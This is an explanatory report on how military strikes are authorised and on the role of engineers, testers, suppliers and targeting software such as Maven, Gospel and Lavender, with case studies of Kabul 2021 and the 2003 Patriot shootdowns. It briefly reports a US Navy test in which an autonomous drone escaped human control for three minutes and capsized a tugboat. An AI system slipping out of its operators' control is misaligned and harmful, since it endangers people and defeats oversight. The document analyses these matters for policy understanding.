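A crew with a scheduled target normally takes off with permission to strike it. Once the joint force commander has approved the missions in an air tasking order, the air component commander passes engagement authority to the crews who fly them. A crew that waits in the air for targets may not have this permission and, according to the U.S. Air Force, may need clearance from controllers in a radar aircraft or from a forward air controller, a specialist on the ground or in another aircraft who directs strikes. A short-notice strike can therefore involve more supervision from outside the cockpit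 at the moment of weapon release than a planned one.

The Air Force recommends giving authority to the command post that has the best information and can speak directly to the crew. The joint force commander may delegate authority over time-sensitive targets to the air component commander, who may pass it on to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of the combat operations division. Either of them may let a crew decide, provided the crew can confirm that stated criteria are met. NATO doctrine allows similar delegation after the commander has considered the kind of target, the risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage.

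RUSI notes that ministers and senior officials still make the decisions on very sensitive targets, so a force needs reliable communications from the defence ministry to a crew at the front. If the link fails, the crew cannot lawfully strike on the assumption that the minister would have agreed, because it lacks the authority to do so.

Delegation also changes when a senior commander decides. The commander settles a whole class of cases in advance, and a subordinate later judges whether a particular case belongs to that class. The commander's guidance must cover at least the priorities, the criteria for time-sensitive targets and the action that crews may take against them. It should also state how much risk the commander will tolerate. The rules of engagement, casualty thresholds and no-strike list apply to unanticipated targets as well as scheduled ones.

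Staff can also prepare before anyone detects a target by keeping armed aircraft on alert, arranging tankers to refuel them and rehearsing the exchange of information between units. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the key to striking time-sensitive targets successfully is to make as many decisions as possible in advance.

A large war would increase the pressure to delegate. According to RUSI, a force in a counter-terrorism campaign might carry out planned operations once every few weeks and dynamic strikes several times a day, while in industrial warfare it might have to deal with hundreds of targets a day. Mike Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, recalls in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025) that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011. He argues for delegating authority in advance and for a "command rheostat", an adjustable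 policy that tightens control over strategic targets and loosens it over enemy artillery. He adds that the enemy may cut units off from their headquarters, which would leave those without delegated authority unable to attack.

The Libyan figure supports this argument less than it first seems to, because Hart also attributes the limit to a shortage of trained targeting officers, poor data systems and friction between allied governments, none of which delegation would remove. He also advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends. His point about broken communications is harder to answer, because a commander who cannot be reached cannot approve anything.

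Delegating the decision to a lower level does not guarantee that the person who releases the weapon knows more about the target. Ekelhof reports that pilots on dynamic missions receive their instructions during the flight, with only the information they need to strike effectively. A pilot may not know what kind of target it is or why it is being attacked. In other short-notice strikes, the crew may have watched a vehicle for an hour and know more about it than anyone at headquarters. How much the operator must judge depends on which situation applies.

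### An invented example: a launcher in view for 20 minutes

This case and its timings are invented. At 10:00 a mobile missile launcher leaves a tunnel and parks beside a road. It will be back under cover at 10:20. The joint force commander has already designated launchers of this type as time-sensitive targets. A surveillance drone is overhead, and a fighter with guided bombs is waiting a few minutes away.

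| Step | Headquarters approves | Air operations centre approves |
|---|---|---|
| Find: the drone crew notices and reports a large vehicle | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Fix: analysts identify the launcher and locate it | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Track: the drone crew keeps it in view | Alongside the later steps | Alongside the later steps |
| Target: staff check the limits, choose a bomb and estimate collateral damage | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
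| Target: an officer with authority approves | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Engage: the crew receives the order, flies to the release point and drops the bomb, which falls | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time from first sighting to impact | 22 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Assess: the drone crew reports the result | No strike | After impact |

If headquarters has to approve the strike, the launcher disappears two minutes before the bomb could land, and the crew breaks off the attack. If the commander has delegated the decision to the chief of the combat operations division, the bomb lands at 10:17, five minutes earlier. The time for identification stays the same, and three spare minutes remain for another look at the target.

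Requiring central approval can leave less time to identify the target. To consult headquarters and still strike before 10:20, the analysts might cut the fix step from five minutes to three, and even then the bomb would land at the last possible moment. A general would have approved the strike, but on weaker evidence about what the vehicle was.

Headquarters could instead join at 10:02 and follow the identification as it happens. If the commander then needed only two minutes to approve, the bomb would land at 10:18. The U.S. Air Force recommends working in parallel like this. The drawback is that senior officers must give their attention to many detections that lead to no strike.

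Delegation can also mean deciding without useful advice. During those six minutes at headquarters, a legal adviser might have asked whether anyone lived in the house down the road, or a liaison officer might have known that an aid convoy was due. The officer in the operations centre may have neither person at hand, so delegated authority comes with limits. Suppose the chief may approve a strike only if the staff expect no civilian casualties, and the drone shows a family at a farm beside the launcher. The decision then goes up to headquarters and the launcher will probably escape, which the commander accepted as a possibility when setting the limit.

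The Air Force lists further drawbacks of haste. Staff may give less thought to fuses and directions of attack, and a crew already in the air may carry an unsuitable weapon. A diverted aircraft may have no bomb with the delayed fuse that protected the workshop in the earlier example. Its crew may also lack the jamming and other support that planners would have arranged against air defences, and diverting it means that some other target will not be struck. But delay is also risky, because a launcher that escapes may fire its missile.

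### The two methods compared

The table shows the usual pattern in American and NATO practice, but there are many exceptions. For example, a planned strike on a moving vehicle may also involve live video.

| | Planned strike | Short-notice strike |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Days, weeks or months | Minutes or hours, apart from guidance prepared earlier |
| Target engagement authority | The commander approves the target in advance, and the crew then normally holds authority to strike it | The designated officer or controller approves during the mission, or the crew does so within stated criteria |
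| Settled in advance | Usually the specific target, weapon and aim point, as well as the general limits | Rules of engagement, casualty threshold, lists and priorities, but often not the aim point |
| Collateral damage estimate | Specialists can refine the weapon, fuse and direction of attack | Staff work faster, often with the weapons already in the air |
| Who can see the target | Analysts study stored images; the crew may see nothing | Sensor operators and commanders may watch live video; the crew may or may not see it |
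| Legal advice | An adviser reviews the file and attends the boards | An adviser may be on duty in the operations centre; otherwise staff and crew apply advice built into the rules |
| What the operator must judge | Whether conditions still match the plan | Often whether this is the right object and whether civilians have appeared |
| Characteristic weakness | Old information that several reviewers repeat | A hasty or mistaken reading of what people see |

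The row on legal advice is about access to an adviser. The same law applies to both methods, and NATO doctrine requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

### Kabul, 2021: a live picture with the wrong explanation

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation from Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla outside a family home, killing ten civilians. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and commanders expected another attack.

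The American military announced the strike as self-defence, although the team that directed it had watched the car for about eight hours. The team, known as a strike cell, was in Qatar, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. A briefing published by CENTCOM (US Central Command) states that commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Some agreed with what the drones showed and some conflicted with it. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. The cell's strongest lead was a particular compound, and when a white Corolla stopped there, the cell followed the car across the city.

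The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The cell mistook him for an attacker and his errands that day for preparations for an attack. CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians in conflict, lists the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five other children. Seven of the ten were under 18, and the youngest was two.

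The assess step did not correct the mistake. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said that the force had met all its criteria for the attack. He also cited secondary explosions as evidence that the car had contained explosives, Good Morning America reported. The belief that had led to the strike now shaped how the military interpreted its effects. Later that month the Pentagon admitted its error, and General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike "a tragic mistake", according to CBS News.

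Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that his team interviewed 29 people. He found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no criminal negligence or violation of law. Stars and Stripes (2021) adds that he also listed the heightened threat as a cause. The full report was classified, so outsiders could not check how he had weighed the evidence.

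*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. It explains how eight hours of watching could make the team more confident without making it more accurate. In an invented example, analysts begin by thinking a driver is equally likely to be a bomber or a harmless motorist. They see him do five things, such as loading containers or picking up a passenger, and judge that a bomber would be twice as likely as a harmless motorist to do each one. If they treat the five observations as separate evidence, the odds that he is a bomber double five times, from even to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. But if a harmless motorist would do each of these things just as often, the odds should have stayed even, and more hours of similar footage would have made the error worse.

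The breakdowns in communication left fewer chances to challenge this interpretation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, support teams could give the strike cell context only through a secure chat system. People under pressure can easily miss a written doubt among other messages. The U.S. Air Force recommends a single team for all dynamic targets in an operations centre because separate teams may become isolated and share less information. The Kabul case shows that contact between teams does not solve this problem if it is too limited for them to debate a doubt.

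Said's team also found evidence of a child at the site in video recorded two minutes before the launch, though they were studying it carefully and without time pressure. Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing within the cell and with its supporting teams, and better assessment of whether civilians are present.

Said judged the cell's conclusion incorrect but "not unreasonable" on the information it had, Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10* reports. He recommended no disciplinary action. CIVIC responded by calling for long-overdue changes to American policy on lethal force. Even if Said was right about each individual, his finding is little evidence that the arrangement they worked in was sound, because reasonable people had watched a man for most of a day and found nothing that persuaded them he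 was an aid worker.

### Fresh information and time to think

At Belgrade and Minab, the information about the target was wrong before the mission began, and nobody corrected it during later reviews. The Kabul team had current information and knew exactly where the car was, but misunderstood what its driver was doing. In NATO's terms, Kabul and Minab were both errors about function, but they called for different remedies. The reviewers at Minab needed to consult a newer source. The Kabul team was already receiving new footage and needed someone assigned to explain it on the assumption that the driver was innocent.

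Less time does not always mean less control, because control also depends on how recently someone has looked at the target. Even after months of analysis, a planned strike may rely on a description that is years out of date. A short-notice strike may follow only ten minutes of analysis, but if it relies on video a few seconds old, the crew can stop when they see children enter a building.

Military planners can combine advance study of a target with a fresh check before the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to check during execution that a planned target still serves its purpose and that its location is accurate, and the six steps can lead to a planned strike being cancelled. On-call strikes go further, because people have time to study the target in advance and must also detect it again before the attack, as happened at Sami Ghar.

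Short-notice targeting has relied on a great deal of surveillance. Hart points out that American and allied methods in Iraq and Afghanistan depended on control of the air, which let vulnerable surveillance aircraft operate, and on access to space and freedom from serious cyber disruption. He expects none of these conditions to hold against an equal opponent. In such a war, a force might have to strike quickly without the continuous video that makes quick strikes easier to correct.

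Little published evidence compares how often planned (deliberate) and short-notice (dynamic) targeting go wrong. The detailed American procedures in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) are restricted. Odom's *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* reports that US Army divisions in several exercises abandoned their deliberate plans on the day and struck targets dynamically. The divisions did not record damage separately for the two methods, so they could not tell which had produced their results.

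## What do engineers, testers and suppliers decide before a weapon is fielded?

Suppose software, rather than a drone crew, had spotted the missile launcher that came out of the tunnel. The analysts would still have had a few minutes to identify it. But long before then, engineers would have decided what the software counts as a launcher, how closely a vehicle must match before the software alerts anyone, and what the analysts see on their screen.

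Government experts discussed such early decisions in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Their 2018 report listed six stages in a weapon's life at which people interact with it. In 2019 they added the principle that this interaction, at whatever stages it takes place, should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. They did not settle how far careful work at one stage can make up for the absence of a person at another. The table lists the six stages, with added examples.

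| Stage | Who takes part | A decision that can shape a later strike |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction before development | Ministers, defence officials | Whether to develop a weapon that selects its own targets |
| Research and development | Engineers, suppliers, officers who write the requirements | Which sensor readings indicate a target |
| Testing, evaluation and certification | Testers, lawyers, safety officials | Which conditions to test, and how many errors to accept |
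| Deployment, training, command and control | Commanders, instructors | Which operating mode to use, and what crews practise |
| Use and abort | Commanders, operators | Whether to activate the weapon, and when to stop it |
| Assessment after use | Analysts, investigators, engineers | Whether to change the software or the training |

### What engineers build in

A target profile may rely on shape, heat, speed, radar reflection or radio signals. In older weapons, engineers specify these characteristics directly. Some naval mines respond to the magnetic field and noise of a large ship. Machine-learning software derives the characteristics from labelled examples, so the people who collect and label the examples decide much of what the weapon treats as a target. If every pickup truck with a long load in the training images is carrying a rocket tube, the software may respond the same way to a plumber's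 truck full of pipes. Labelling can also involve a legal judgement. Someone who labels every man with a rifle as a fighter puts armed shepherds and police officers in the same class as soldiers.

Designers then decide how much of the software's uncertainty the operator can see. The software may score a vehicle 0.55 as a launcher and 0.40 as a mobile crane, while the screen shows only the word "launcher". The screen may also omit the age of the intelligence. Users may assume that the software will warn them if it is old, as some staff reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike. Automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine proposes, makes such omissions more dangerous.

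Engineers choose the default settings, which determine what happens when nobody acts. If a countdown ends in an attack unless the operator objects, an operator who is distracted and doesn't respond has in effect consented. Engineers can instead make the countdown end without an attack if the operator doesn't respond. They also choose whether a weapon that loses radio contact turns back, waits or carries on.

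Whether an operator can abort a strike also depends on the weapon's design. An operator who notices a mistake ten seconds before impact cannot stop the strike if aborting takes fifteen. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), which argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons, mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize.

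### A cut-off in numbers

In this invented example, software scores every vehicle from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles a missile launcher and flags those at or above a cut-off. It scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers and 9,900 are ordinary lorries.

| Cut-off | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Lorries wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
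| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.80 finds 30 more launchers and wrongly flags 89 more lorries, about three for each extra launcher. Lowering it again to 0.50 finds only 15 more launchers and wrongly flags another 396 lorries, about 26 for each. Of these three settings, 0.80 is the best choice only for someone who considers a missed launcher between about 3 and 26 times as bad as a wrongly flagged lorry. An engineer who chose 0.80 because it performed well in the laboratory has made that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

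If analysts examine every flagged vehicle, a false alarm may waste a few minutes of their time, but if a weapon attacks every vehicle it flags, a false alarm may kill the driver. The person who sets the cut-off for flagging makes part of the targeting decision in both cases, but a much larger part in the second. A commander who later activates the weapon needs to know the cut-off and its consequences.

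With the same cut-off, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common launchers are. In an area with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, a cut-off of 0.80 would flag 8 launchers and about 100 lorries, so 7 per cent of the flags would be correct. On a test range with 500 launchers and 500 lorries, it would flag 400 launchers and 5 lorries, so 99 per cent would be correct. The testers could truthfully report the 99 per cent figure, but it would badly mislead a commander who relied on it in the field.

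### What testers choose to test

Testers also choose the weather, the terrain and the behaviour of the simulated enemy. If they use only parked vehicles in clear weather, they learn little about how the software handles dust, camouflage or decoys. A real enemy may cover its launchers with lorry tarpaulins once it works out what the software looks for. Engineers could then lower the cut-off for flagging a launcher so that the software finds them again, but it would also flag more real lorries.

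In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports answers from one official on each project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said the requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three said they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

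Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and finding a risk can be a sign of careful testing. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because without monitoring a force may not discover that field conditions differ from test conditions. The Pentagon division that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

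Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them partly by how they fly. It can launch its missiles automatically or on the crew's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because of a fault on board. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired because they believed they were defending themselves.

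In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry, which found that the classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The battery was also operating on its own, without its full communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, with little practice in detecting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

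Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The commander meant only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the period when Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken even one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real targets. Classification rules that suit a base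 under heavy missile attack are more dangerous where many friendly aircraft are flying.

The software, the identification fault and the planning of aircraft routes all contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The crew could have held fire, but engineers had written the classification rules, instructors had taught the crew to act quickly, and the Army had sent the battery into action without its full communications equipment.

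### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, even if a private company makes the weapon. The treaty doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings, and only a minority of parties are known to conduct such reviews systematically. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

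Reviewers examine how the weapon is expected to be used and may attach conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns. They cannot approve future attacks, because a commander can use a lawful weapon unlawfully.

A review of a conventional bomb remains useful because next year's bombs will work the same way. Software may change every month, and retraining it on new images can unintentionally alter how it responds to other objects. The ICRC's 2006 guide treats a modification that alters a weapon's function as a reason for a new review, but does not specify how large a software change must be to require one. Urgent repairs may arrive too late if lawyers repeat the whole review after every update, but without any new review their approval may apply to a version no longer in use.

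States can specify in advance which changes require a new review, such as a new type of target, a different cut-off or use in a different environment. Someone still has to classify each update as major or minor. If the engineers do this, they also decide whether a lawyer sees the change. Good records make it easier to check their decisions. Pentagon rules in force since September 2026 require software teams to record the AI models and versions they use to write or test code, and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

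In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed another Pentagon memorandum, intended to speed up the approval of weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memorandum also requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is a reasonable concern when enemy drones are already attacking their troops. These terms may have changed, since Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November.

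Lawyers must also decide whether software that only proposes targets needs a weapon review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise a state might thoroughly review a drone but not the program that chooses its targets.

### Directive 3000.09

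The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use a weapon. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation.

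The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop". This is true only if "in the loop" includes someone who activates the weapon and takes no further part.

Developers must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The weapon should operate within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it should stop or seek further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch functions on and off. After any later change to the weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work.

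Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reports that this requirement does not cover early research and field experiments, and that the deputy secretary of defense can waive either review for urgent military need. The directive also exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that protect bases from missiles. A new system like Patriot could therefore avoid these reviews, although it would still need testing and legal review. In October 2023 the Pentagon was keeping quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2023), so outsiders could not judge how strict they were.

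President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to issue the update within 90 days, by early September, and required a review every year thereafter. No revised text appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version remains the latest publicly available.

Other documents suggest where policy is heading. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters saw the text, and their account in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a future in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.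 In late September Hegseth told a Pentagon office to develop a new way to buy autonomous systems that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### Does a supplier have a say?

Many of the engineers who make these technical choices work for suppliers, so suppliers influence strikes even if they never discuss military policy. In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fell out over whether a supplier may also forbid certain uses of its product.

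The Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in March 2025 and that September insisted that it be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. According to the petition, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon later adopted a general policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

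Anthropic maintained that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The first claim is about the product's limits, which its maker may know better than the buyer. Those limits could change as the technology improves, whereas the second claim is about who should decide.

The government held that the armed forces, acting within the law, should decide how to use the tools they buy. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, and that contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in their military work. Under Trump's June memorandum, which extended the principle to all companies, none should be able to disable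 or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

A supplier's power over a military system depends on how it restricts the system's use. If it refuses a contract, the military can look for another supplier. If it builds the system to refuse certain tasks and discloses this, the military can test for those refusals and plan around them. If it can secretly change or disable the system during an operation, it has a veto that no commander gave it. The government's case is strongest against this last power. But even under a contract for "any lawful use", the supplier still chooses much of the training data and many of the default settings, so the military's own testers need to find out what it chose.

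The courts have ruled on procurement law and free speech, not on whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which led to two cases. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block work that the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depended on what the company did, not why.

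Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the second designation stands, and the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

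## What does decision-support software change in the chain?

American targeting staff have used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, the armed forces' main targeting software. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to bring machine learning into military work. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, a projection based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents and public Pentagon demonstrations, so its account is a better guide to how the software should work than to how tired staff use it in a war.

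### From sensor data to an order

Suppose that staff in an air operations centre are working in Maven when the mobile launcher comes out of its tunnel.

Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radars and radio interception on one map. These data come in different formats, and analysts used to consult several separate systems to see them, sometimes on paper printouts. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024. A radar contact, a satellite image and an intercepted signal might all appear at the same spot beside the road, which helps analysts if all three come from the same launcher. But if the software wrongly joins an old report of a launcher to a new image of a lorry, analysts see one well-supported target instead of two weak clues.

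Maven also *detects objects*. Its image-recognition models search pictures and live video and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. Analysts then confirm or correct the label. Without this help, nobody would look at most of the pictures. An executive of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day's images from the company's satellites. But analysts who look mainly at the boxes may overlook a launcher that the models missed.

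The software can then *propose and rank targets*. According to Hvylya, the Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Staff still have to decide what makes a target important, and in a planned campaign they should base this on the commander's objectives. If the ranking is poor, the commander may never see an important target.

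Maven helps staff *match a weapon to the target* by listing the available aircraft and other weapons and comparing them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. It might rank a fighter four minutes away above a drone nine minutes away, even if the drone carries a smaller bomb that would spare the farm next to the launcher. If the ranking does not include expected damage nearby, the staff have to notice that difference themselves.

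Finally, Maven *passes the proposal along for a decision*. A user can go from a yellow box to an order, and then watch the result, without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Rudaw, relaying a magazine report, adds that Maven can apply automated legal reasoning to a proposed strike. That could mean checking coordinates against a no-strike list, which a program can do easily, or assessing proportionality, which requires judgement.

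Language models such as Claude let analysts ask questions about all this material in ordinary language. The models can also summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. A commander who reads a summary depends on the model to have included any doubt an analyst expressed, even if it was only a sentence long.

Staff can use these functions for short-notice targets as well as planned ones. Military Times (2025) reports that software developed under Maven gave live recommendations to dynamic targeting teams during a four-day US Air Force exercise.

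### What armed forces say about their systems

Central Command has confirmed that it uses AI tools to manage data in the war against Iran. RTÉ reports that its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that the tools could do in seconds work that takes hours or days. Claude's part in choosing targets is known only from press reports. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026), so outsiders do not know how many of the targets the software proposed or how often staff rejected its proposals.

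Israel has used at least two decision-support systems in Gaza. One, Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. The Israeli military said in 2023 that Gospel helped it produce targets quickly, and that it wanted each recommendation to match an analyst's own identification. How much that identification adds depends on whether the analyst makes it before or after seeing the recommendation. Mimran, a lawyer who has taken part in Israeli deliberations on targets, told SIGNAL Media that commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations.

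The other system, Lavender, deals with people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the military knew that about one name in ten was wrong. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could go through all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour shifts, and a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 names were wrong.

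The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) also say the early reports of decisions made within seconds are probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post article, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Records of how long officers spent on each name could settle the dispute, but Israel has not published any. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose how much confidence to require.

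Britain is still designing its system. The Digital Targeting Web, which the government announced in May 2025, is a plan to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed services. According to the UK Defence Journal, it aims to "sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster than" the enemy. RUSI found no agreement among British officials about how much it would change. A senior policymaker called current targeting policy "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades, while slides that the Ministry of Defence showed to industry in March 2026 included the principle "automation by default, human by exception". Official policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". These three positions could be compatible if automation means sorting images, but not if it means approving strikes. RUSI reports that the people who will use the system often lack a shared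 understanding of their future role.

### Nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours

Reports of nearly 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours of the Iran campaign have led many people to ask how anyone could have reviewed them. That rate is about one strike every 48 seconds. If 20 teams had reviewed the targets in parallel during those hours, each team would have had about 16 minutes per target.

The count is uncertain, though. India TV (2026), relaying The Washington Post, and NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* refer to about 900 missiles, and a force may fire several missiles at one target. Central Command counted 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The result changes with the figure:

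| Assumption | Average interval between targets | Time per target for 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 900 strikes on separate targets in 12 hours | 48 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 900 missiles in 12 hours, two for each target | 96 seconds | 32 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |

These figures don't measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because the review may have taken place long before the attack. If the 20 teams had prepared 900 files over 90 working days before the war, they would have finished ten a day in total, and each team would have spent two working days on each file. The force could still have attacked all 900 targets in 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds.

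American and Israeli staff had collected data on Iran for decades, so they had probably reviewed many of the targets in advance. Files reviewed in advance can still be out of date, as the entry for the school in Minab was. To judge the quality of the review, an outsider would need to know how long each reviewer worked on a file, when somebody last checked it against a new source, and how many proposals the reviewers rejected.

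The pace after the first day is better evidence of the force's capacity to develop new targets. By 9 April Central Command had counted more than 13,000 targets, according to Vision of Humanity. Excluding the first day, that is about 12,000 over 40 days, or 300 a day, at least ten times NATO's rate in Libya. The stock of prepared files must have run down over those weeks, so staff presumably developed a growing share of the targets during the war.

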